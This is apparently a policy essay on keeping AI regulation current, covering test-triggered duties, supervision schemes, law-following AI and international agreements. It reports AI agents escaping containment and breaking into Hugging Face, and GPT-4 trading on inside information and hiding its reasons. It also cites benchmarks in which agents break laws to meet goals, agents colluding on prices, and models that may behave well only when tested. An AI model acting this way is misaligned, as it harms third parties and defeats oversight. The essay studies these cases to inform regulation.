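A statute can also set out duties in advance that take effect when a model reaches a certain test result, so no official has to notice first that the technology has changed. For instance, if a model scores above a set level on a hacking test, its developer would immediately have to strengthen security and admit inspectors.

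Anthropic's safety framework contains a trigger of this kind, and recent events show how such a trigger can go wrong. The company must meet further commitments once AI has "dramatically accelerated" its progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this means progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, read METR's findings and thought the company had already crossed it.

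METR's central estimate was that the pace of AI R&D had doubled, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A regulator who had to prove a doubling would therefore struggle. Outsiders cannot settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The law should not let the company decide whether the threshold has been met. It could apply the duty whenever the estimated range includes the threshold, unless the company shows that the true figure is lower. The regulator should see the unredacted evidence.

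Cautious triggers produce false alarms. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 2.2 safe ones, so more than half of the alarms will be false. If each alarm led to a three-month halt, companies would soon persuade politicians to abolish the test.

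If regulators halt only models that also fail a second test, false alarms fall to about one every four or five years, but the chance of missing a dangerous model rises from 10% to 19%. These figures assume that both tests have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. It therefore makes sense for regulators to require cheap precautions, such as constant monitoring, when a model fails the first test, while the second is under way.

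An emergency stop power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is for cases where even a few days of testing would take too long. The US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 three days after its second crash, long before investigators finished their work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the precedent of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. But when China introduced an automatic halt in January 2016, it closed the stock markets twice in the first week. Regulators then suspended it because investors seemed to be selling faster to get out before the next halt. An AI developer that expected a stop might similarly rush to finish a training run.

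### Paying private regulators to keep up

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* in 2023. In their proposal, as summarised in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that compete to oversee AI developers, and audits those regulators. A private regulator could write its own technical requirements and replace them whenever the technology changed, without waiting for a legislature. It would have a bigger role than the auditors in the FRONTIER Act, who would check developers but not make the rules.

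A private regulator could pay engineers well and might invent better ways to monitor models, since a cheaper method that achieved the same outcome would attract more clients. But a lenient regulator would attract clients too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless. The government would have to be able to recognise lenient regulators and withdraw their licences.

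The government can judge private regulators by their results when the harm is common, as with fraud, because it can compare how often each regulator's clients cause it. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and another's a 0.1% risk. After ten years, the first still has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about a 99% chance, so the government could hardly tell them apart by results. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to everyday harms from AI than to the dangers that most worry people about frontier models.

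### Early warning, modelled on bank supervision

Mehta proposes borrowing from Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the 2008 crisis. Those rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and regulators can require even more during a credit boom. Mehta would apply the same logic to the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and the least covered by law.

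Laboratories, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to specialists in the relevant area (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or model theft), who would have a response planned in advance. It could also notice patterns that no single laboratory can see, such as the same trick for bypassing safeguards working at two laboratories in the same month.

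Each system would also get three scores. One estimates how much damage it could do if it misbehaved:

compute at risk = C × A × R

*C* is the computation used in training. *A* rates the system's autonomy from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* rates how many users and other systems it can affect in the same way. For example, a hypothetical model with *C* = 2 × 10^26, *A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.1 scores 10^25. If its developer connects it to more of the company's computers and *R* rises to 0.4, its score rises to 4 × 10^25. The developer would then have to add safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or another audit, even though neither the model nor the law had changed.

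Another score counts the hours that testers spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's illustration, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only the public version counts as 0.2. A company could raise the score for 1,000 hours of testing by independent outsiders from 200 to 1,000 by giving them full access. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

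Requirements would tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced unusually fast and relax when progress slowed. Mehta hopes companies and politicians would tolerate such rules for longer than rules that only get stricter. Officials would revise the reporting scheme at least once a year, and a dangerous test result could immediately trigger tighter controls on a system.

The scores look more precise than they are. If the estimates of *A* and *R* were each wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of four. Companies would also choose favourable estimates, as banks did. Bank regulators responded by barring banks from using their own models to reduce their calculated risk below 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta proposes standard tables and outside audits for the same purpose, but concedes that the scheme could provide "false assurance", partly because AI changes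 within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years.

The US agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to demand these reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. A future hostile government could also use the clearinghouse to spy on companies or punish them. Mehta would therefore restrict what officials may do with the reports and let the scheme continue only if the legislature periodically renewed it. The clearinghouse is the more promising half of the proposal, because it would be useful even if the formula were wrong.

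### Could regulators use AI to keep pace?

Some of a regulator's work is well suited to AI. If software picked out the most suspicious 2% of the 141,000 transcripts from Anthropic's tests, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would have 2,820 to read, which would take each evaluator about 13 hours instead of four months. METR already does something similar in its own evaluations, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which a model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs.

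AI has been less helpful with work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But this limit may not last, since newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks and models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. AI also cannot do much about political bargaining, which took up half of the time between the draft AI Act and the start of enforcement.

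The regulator would then depend on the companies it regulates, because they make the best models. A company could raise its prices, change the model without warning or withdraw it during a dispute. It might also learn from the regulator's questions what the regulator suspected. A model might miss the faults of another model from the same developer because they share blind spots. Regulators could reduce these risks by using models from several developers and running downloadable ones on their own computers, even if those are less capable.

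Regulators could also plant 100 known violations in a set of logs and count how many the software finds. If it finds 90, they know roughly how far to trust it with that kind of violation, but they learn little about violations that nobody thought to plant. An official would have to check and explain each finding personally, because a company appealing a fine will ask for the evidence, and a flag from the software is weak evidence on its own.

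### When nobody can tell what a system can do

So far the difficulty has mostly been that laws are passed late. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between systems that companies build faster than anyone can check and systems that nobody understands. They regard the former as a choice, because checking takes time that competing companies don't want to spend. They want laboratories to publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If a laboratory finishes a model every 10 weeks and a thorough check takes 14, the checkers fall four weeks further behind with each model. A legislature could end this by prohibiting the use of a model until the check is complete, though progress would be slower.

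A legal deadline does not help if evaluators finish on time but still don't know what the system can do. There are signs that this is becoming more likely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR had unusually deep access when it investigated Anthropic, yet researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN that safeguards may fail once systems can understand and plan around them. Most remedies for slow law are much less effective when evaluators can't tell what a system can do.

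| Remedy | If the law is merely slow | If nobody can assess the system |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated powers | Officials can change a threshold in months | Officials don't know which threshold to choose |
| Review and sunset clauses | Legislators have to look again | They look again with no better evidence |
| Duties triggered by tests | Duties apply at once | A low score proves little |
| Frequently revised codes | Good practice spreads quickly | Can still require containment |
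| Regulatory markets | Private firms can adapt quickly | The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones |
| Early-warning supervision | Safeguards rise with risk | Incident reports still help, but the scores mostly do not |
| Emergency stops | Officials can act before the law changes | Work if someone notices in time and can still switch the system off |

The rules that best survive changes in the technology concern things an inspector can observe without understanding the model: how much computation a company uses, which networks its systems can reach, how many copies are running and whether the off switch works. A regulator could forbid the company with several hundred unattended agents from running more than 20 without a qualified person on duty, and inspectors could check compliance from logs and staff rotas. Such rules are close to Collingridge's advice, because they let people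 correct mistakes without having to predict them.

Such rules would restrict many harmless systems along with any dangerous ones, and they could last indefinitely if nobody found a way to show that a system was safe. A law should therefore state what evidence would justify lifting them. NASA faced a similar problem in 1969, when nobody could rule out that astronauts would bring back harmful microbes from the Moon. It quarantined the Apollo 11 crew for about three weeks and dropped the practice after three landings produced no sign of life. But the quarantine was flawed from the start, because the recovery team opened the capsule's hatch at sea and let cabin air escape. OpenAI's agents also escaped an environment meant to contain them, so inspectors should test containment before relying on it.

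## Could AI systems themselves be made to follow the law?

Containment limits the damage an agent can do when it misbehaves. Developers could also try to build agents that refuse to break the law. Few AI laws require this, because they bind the people who build and run AI. A company could publish its safety framework, file every report on time and comply fully with California's SB 53 while its agents committed ordinary fraud. A requirement on the agent's own conduct would oblige it to turn down an illegal job, as an honest accountant would.

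Autonomous agents make this idea attractive because they can act illegally without any human intending it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would probably be a crime if a person did it. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked them to, and most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone to convict. A large illegal scheme also usually needs many people's help, and some of them refuse or go to the police. Replacing those people with agents that do whatever their user wants weakens this safeguard.

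In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that society has not rejected them.

### What a law-following agent would do

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the bounds of the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the user and they expect to get away with it. A competent henchman would still obey many laws to avoid getting its user caught.

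A law-following agent would have to find the laws that apply to a task, reason about them, notice when they change and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to give agents a general disposition to obey the law instead of a fixed list of commands.

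The agent would not have to obey every law. In *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early version of the idea, O'Keefe referred only to "some defined set of human-originating rules". The later proposal prioritizes the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic duties not to injure others. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule. But it could not rely on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, because none of these would make the action legal.

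Others have made similar proposals, including Jeffrey Johnston, who argued for "AI safety via law" in 2023. One attraction is that legislatures have already written the rules. Companies write their own principles for their models, and these choices can be unpopular. Google's were in 2024, when its effort to make Gemini's pictures more diverse produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law has more legitimacy than any company's values, and that courts can settle disputes about what it means.

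### Duties without rights

An AI system is not a legal person, but O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without any rights. The law would treat an agent's actions as its own. They point out that rights and duties don't have to go together. A baby, for example, has rights but hardly any duties. Their proposal would probably be compatible with the laws in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to AI.

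O'Keefe and colleagues answer critics' objection that an AI agent is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, they argue, but if a knife could tell that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many offences depend on what the offender intended, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything. The proposal treats intention largely as a matter of function, so a system intends a result if it plans for it and adjusts its actions to bring it about. A court could look for such a plan in an agent's logs without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

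An AI agent could not pay a fine, so its legal duties would mainly serve as a standard for judging the humans responsible for it. A court would ask whether the agent had done something that would be illegal for a person, and then whether its developer or user had taken enough care to prevent it. This seems a sensible way to stop companies from avoiding a duty by giving an employee's job to software. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that imposing legal duties without granting rights has an ugly precedent in slavery. They also doubt that a society that relied on agents could deny them rights forever.

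### Permission before deployment

A legislature could require whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent to ensure that it follows the law. Penalties after the event have the same weaknesses here as they do for any AI developer. Legal immunities also often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits, so a government staffed by AI henchmen could abuse its power with little risk.

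O'Keefe and colleagues would deal with this by testing agents beforehand. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a sensitive government job would need permission, which they would get only if the agent reached a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. They are less sure about requiring licences for private companies' agents, because licensing every agent could hold back harmless products. A lighter rule would make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how well the agents do in tests.

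They also suggest other kinds of pressure. Courts could let people cancel a contract that a henchman tricked them into. The government's own AI agents could refuse to deal with uncertified agents. Manufacturers might design chips that run only certified agents, though this would give whoever issued the certificates great power over everyone's computers.

More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their main ideas but warns that participants may disagree with many of them.

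### Legal alignment

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a wider research programme. O'Keefe is a co-author, along with Iason Gabriel and Gillian Hadfield, so the paper is more an extension of the earlier proposal than an independent endorsement of it. It describes three ways to use law in the design of AI.

| What developers borrow from law | Example |
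|---|---|
| The content of legal rules | An agent building a website checks the licence before copying a photograph |
| Methods of interpretation | An agent told to "respect privacy" looks at earlier cases and the purpose of the instruction before it identifies an anonymous account |
| Legal relationships | An agent handling someone's money stays within its authority, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when unsure |

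The last of these draws on *agency law*, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. It would suit the company that left several hundred agents running for a month. An agent unsure whether it could enter another firm's network would have to stop and ask, so someone would have to be available to answer.

Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance by AI systems as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal. They also argue that it cannot replace regulation of developers, who should remain liable even if they designed their systems to obey the law. To make compliance enforceable, they suggest compulsory tests before and after release, safety cases, certification for high-risk uses and reports of incidents in which an agent broke the law. They find that the main American and European laws lack most of these measures.

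### Do current models obey the law?

Current models often break the law in tests when obeying it would get in the way of a goal. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with one to 40 scenarios, using models older than today's best, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

The Aithos Foundation built a test called LARA, which puts a model in a simulated business with email, customer records and other tools. In one scenario, the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to every customer, and an elderly woman is worried about routine notices from her device. Exploiting her confusion would break the EU's AI Act. All the models tried to sell her an upgrade, and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might pay. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* reports more than 3,000 runs with 12 models and ten scenarios. The models complied with EU law in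 7% to 54% of runs. Three AI judges scored the runs, and human reviewers agreed with them 96.7% of the time.

This test was harsh because the testers had not told the models to obey EU law, and the AI that played the customer or manager could read a model's private reasoning and adjust its pressure. Aithos then ran the scenarios again, giving each model the text of the law and examples of the breaches to avoid. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that average compliance rose only from 31% to 44%, and that the best model reached about 70%. One reader objected that the company in these scenarios also tells the agent to do the illegal thing, so the agent has contradictory orders. Another replied that this happens in real companies, where the legal department writes one instruction and the marketing department another. Both are right, and the test shows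 whether an agent will refuse an illegal order but gives little evidence of how often it would break the law without one.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models, ten of them with downloadable weights, as purchasing agents choosing a supplier of toner cartridges under an invented environmental law. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the law cost $2,400. When the prompt said the law "requires" a certified supplier, ten of the 12 models complied every time. The researchers then mentioned a fine of $2,400 and said an audit was unlikely. The table shows how often five of the models complied.

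| Model | The law "requires" certification | The same, with a small and unlikely fine | Urgent deadline, despite an order to follow all laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

Some models apparently treated the fine as a price, as offenders do in Gary Becker's account of deterrence. But telling them that another company had been fined could increase compliance. In one version, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, which suggests that regulators should publicise their penalties.

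The deadline results come from a version that mentioned the regulation without commanding the agent to comply, so they are not directly comparable with the other columns. The study's overall compliance rates, from 43.5% to 89.5%, also understate compliance because they include a version that told the agent the rule was "not mandatory". With about 25 trials in each condition, small differences could be luck, but the drop from 100% to 34% is much too large to be explained that way.

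Other tests had similar results. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt told agents to collect data from 1,626 popular websites that forbid it, and most agents complied with the ban less than 5% of the time. Ignoring a website's terms is not always illegal, though. heise online's *Goal or Rules* describes a test with 40 scenarios in which agents broke safety rules to reach a goal 30% to 50% of the time on average. *EU-Agent-Bench* uses a fairer design, in which the user asks for something harmless that the agent can do either legally or illegally. A regulator would need both designs to detect agents that obey illegal orders as well as those that choose illegal methods by themselves.

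### A price-fixing offer

Suppose a flour mill uses an AI agent to buy wheat, and the manager has told it to cut the price it pays by 8% by Friday. A rival mill's agent writes to it that both mills are paying $240 a tonne, and that the farmers will have to accept $220 if neither mill offers more.

American law forbids this under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied the act to sugar refiners who had agreed on what to pay beet growers. The mill's lawyers could turn the law into an instruction: never agree on a price with a competitor or its agent, refuse any such offer, report it to a named lawyer, and keep bidding as if the offer had never been made. They would also have to explain when joint buying is legal, as it often is for groups of hospitals. An agent under pressure might then describe the rival's deal as a legal buying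 group.

A law-following agent would refuse, report the offer and tell the manager that it could not find a legal way to save 8% by Friday. A henchman would estimate the chance of getting caught. In an awkward intermediate case, the agent refuses in writing and then bids $220 anyway. Matching a rival's price without an agreement is usually legal, but a court might suspect that the refusal was for show.

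The instruction might not work as the lawyers expect. Researchers have mostly studied sellers and have found opposite effects. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to cost, below the normal competitive level. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, and those also told to avoid collusion charged $1.90. But the agents told to avoid collusion made lower profits, so they may have been pricing badly rather than colluding.

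An auditor could run the agent through 1,000 simulated auctions, some with the illegal offer and some without, and vary the deadline and the manager's hints. Reading the agent's explanations would also help, since Okamoto and colleagues found that the agents mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations. But explanations may be less useful for detecting price-fixing. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level, and concludes that an auditor cannot detect collusion from reasoning alone. The survey adds that one firm's records are not enough, so the auditor would need the rival's too.

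Prices alone don't prove a cartel either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that a cartel needs a way to punish members who cheat. The auditor could therefore play the rival and offer farmers $230. If the mill's agent bids prices up until the rival returns to $220, and then drops back to $220 too, it is probably enforcing a deal. If the agent carries on as before, the low bids may have an innocent cause.

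Even if the agent refuses all 1,000 offers, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would accept fewer than about three in 1,000. At that rate, if copies of the agent received 100,000 such offers a year, they could still accept about 300. Real offers might also be more tempting than simulated ones.

### Unjust laws, loopholes and borders

The law is incomplete, and some laws are wicked. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not help carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights as a limit. But letting an agent pick which laws to follow gives it, or its developer, a dangerous amount of discretion. It would be safer to let agents decline to help with an unjust law without letting them break other laws to resist it. A clerk who refuses to draw up a deportation list is less of a threat to everyone else than one who sabotages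 the computer system, even if both have good motives.

Perfect obedience to the law could also be harmful. Legislators write speed limits knowing that a driver may break them to get someone to hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore allow some legal risk, but nobody has worked out how much is acceptable.

A capable agent could obey the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. It might search the whole tax code for a loophole no human had noticed and use it for a million clients before the legislature could respond. Lawyers exploit loopholes too, as Kolt and colleagues point out, though more slowly. They propose training agents to consider a law's purpose as well as its text, and using other AI systems to find loopholes first. Both ideas seem worth trying, but courts often disagree about a law's purpose, and a list of unpatched loopholes would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

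It is also unclear whose law an agent should follow. A company in Texas might run an agent on servers in Ireland for a customer in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues say the applicable law could depend on where the developer, the user, the servers or the people affected are located. Obeying all of these laws would be impossible if two of them conflicted, and it could let the most repressive country involved decide what the agent may write. The choice matters less for physical harm, theft and hacking because most countries forbid them.

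### The alignment problem returns

Some humans want to commit crimes, and an AI perfectly aligned with their wishes would help them. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* overlooked this in arguing that law-following is redundant because an AI that does what humans want will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably follow any set of constraints, including the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and warn that an agent might break the law even if its developer sincerely trained it to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of their proposal, argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting legal compliance. In a 2023 experiment, for example, researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to perform as a trader in a simulated stock market. It traded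 on inside information and then hid its reasons from its manager.

Law can help with the other half of the problem, deciding how an agent should behave. "Do not break into other people's computers" is a better target for training than "be good", and an inspector can test whether an agent obeys it. But a model that can detect that it is being tested may obey only during the test. So a government that licensed agents on their test scores should still limit which networks the agents can reach and pay someone to monitor them.

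## Can the rules hold if other countries do not adopt them?

A government can inspect companies and cut off their networks only where its officials have authority. Suppose the company that left several hundred agents running for a month moves its staff and servers to a country with no AI law. Inspectors from its old country can no longer demand its logs, but its agents can still break into computers in that country.

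A national law can fail even if no developers move abroad, because foreign developers carry on as before. Suppose, for illustration, that the developers in each of three countries have a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe, for a combined chance of about 3%. If one country passes a law that cuts its developers' chance to 0.1%, the combined chance falls only to about 2.1%. If those developers move abroad and take the same risks there, the combined chance stays at about 3% and the country loses the industry.

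Developers would find it hard to move abroad to avoid the rules, because they depend on scarce specialists, rich investors and data centres that take years to build. Foreign rivals not bound by the rules are probably a bigger problem. They also weaken support for a law at home, since its opponents can say it only helps foreign competitors. Llerena (2023) argues in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* that shared rules would lead more developers to adopt safety measures.

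### What a large market can do

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can therefore fine a foreign developer or have its model withdrawn from the EU market without sending officials abroad.

Companies sometimes follow a big market's rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It should be strongest for rules about training, since few developers would train a frontier model twice. Rules about what a model may tell its users will spread less, because a company can apply a filter only where the law requires it.

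The threat of losing a market works only if complying costs a developer less than leaving. Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit in Europe. It would spend $500 million on better security and testing to keep that profit, but it wouldn't give up a model that it expects to make $10 billion elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Market access therefore works well for spreading cheap precautions but poorly for spreading a ban. It also has little effect on models that a foreign company uses only in its own laboratory or that a foreign army builds for itself.

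Small countries have much less bargaining power. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But a developer could ignore a market of fewer than 300,000 people, so Barbados would do better to set the condition jointly with other countries.

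### What scarce chips can do

Frontier developers need very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Llerena notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, overwhelmingly dominates their manufacture. TSMC relies on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, for its most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier countries control. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

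The United States has used this position since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. It tightened the restrictions again just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Unlike market-access rules, export controls can reach developers who sell nothing in the West.

Export controls on chips slow a rival down without making it safer. A Chinese laboratory cannot get the chips by adopting better safeguards, so the controls give it no reason to adopt them. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and every successful Chinese chip factory weakens future threats to withhold them. People can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in another country.

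### What countries have agreed so far

Several international initiatives already exist, but none of them can yet make a developer do anything.

| Initiative | Who has to obey | What they have to do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, once it is in force | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Scrutiny by other members; any penalty comes from national law |
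| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody, legally; governments and companies have signed | Disclose risks, share warnings and be able to shut models down | Bad publicity |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Nobody, legally | Use a channel for AI incidents; involve humans in military decisions | Nothing specified |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Nobody | Agree on a framework within a year | Nothing |

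The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify it, including three members. Even if four countries did so in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027. Until it takes effect, signatories only have to avoid defeating its purpose.

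The convention also has large exemptions. It leaves out national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A state must apply the convention to its own public authorities, but for private companies it can instead take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has done. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's principles to companies. The EU will do this through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what companies in Europe already have to do.

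The Paris Call of 9 November is closer to what frontier developers do. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This second promise covers the testing stage, where the AI Act's reach is in dispute. But developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which each company will presumably judge for itself. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, but only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for harm that crosses borders.

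The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, among them Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk.

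Macron has suggested making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of market access. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If the US authority finds that another country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines cannot start new routes to the United States. For AI, governments would first have to replace phrases like "where appropriate" with requirements an official could check.

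The talks between the United States and China matter more than the Paris Call, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not go into how to define it. Neither side has explained how their understanding on military AI will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

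A hotline for AI incidents could still be useful, although it would not stop anyone from building the systems that cause them. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

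At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

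A year is very little time for this. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July and will meet again in New York in 2027. It is not intended to produce a treaty, according to the Miami Herald. But it includes countries that other talks leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. These countries will use models they had no part in building, and common tests would help them most. He said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)).

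### An agency, a chip agreement and a treaty

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. One, an International AI Agency, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would help countries share research and benefits, and check whether each country properly regulated its developers. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.

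A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to adopt the rules, because those without a regulatory system certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips. This improves on present export controls because a country could get the chips by regulating its developers well. Within each country, a company that refused oversight likewise could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

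The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a stricter proposal in November 2025, in the form of a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. They would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. They would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

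These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow, so no one could train a model like it again. People could keep using existing models. MIRI chose a low limit partly to account for better algorithms. It accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | MIRI's draft treaty |
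|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make frontier development safe | Halt it until it can proceed safely |
| Main duty on states | Regulate developers to a certified standard | Prohibit large training runs and some research |
| What a violator faces | No more advanced chips | Sanctions or other action by members, which may extend to countries that never joined |

### How inspectors would check

Rival governments would not trust each other's promises, so either scheme needs a way to detect a secret training run. Countries would first declare the location, chip count and power use of each of their large data centres. Other governments could check these declarations against satellite images, electricity supplies and chip sales.

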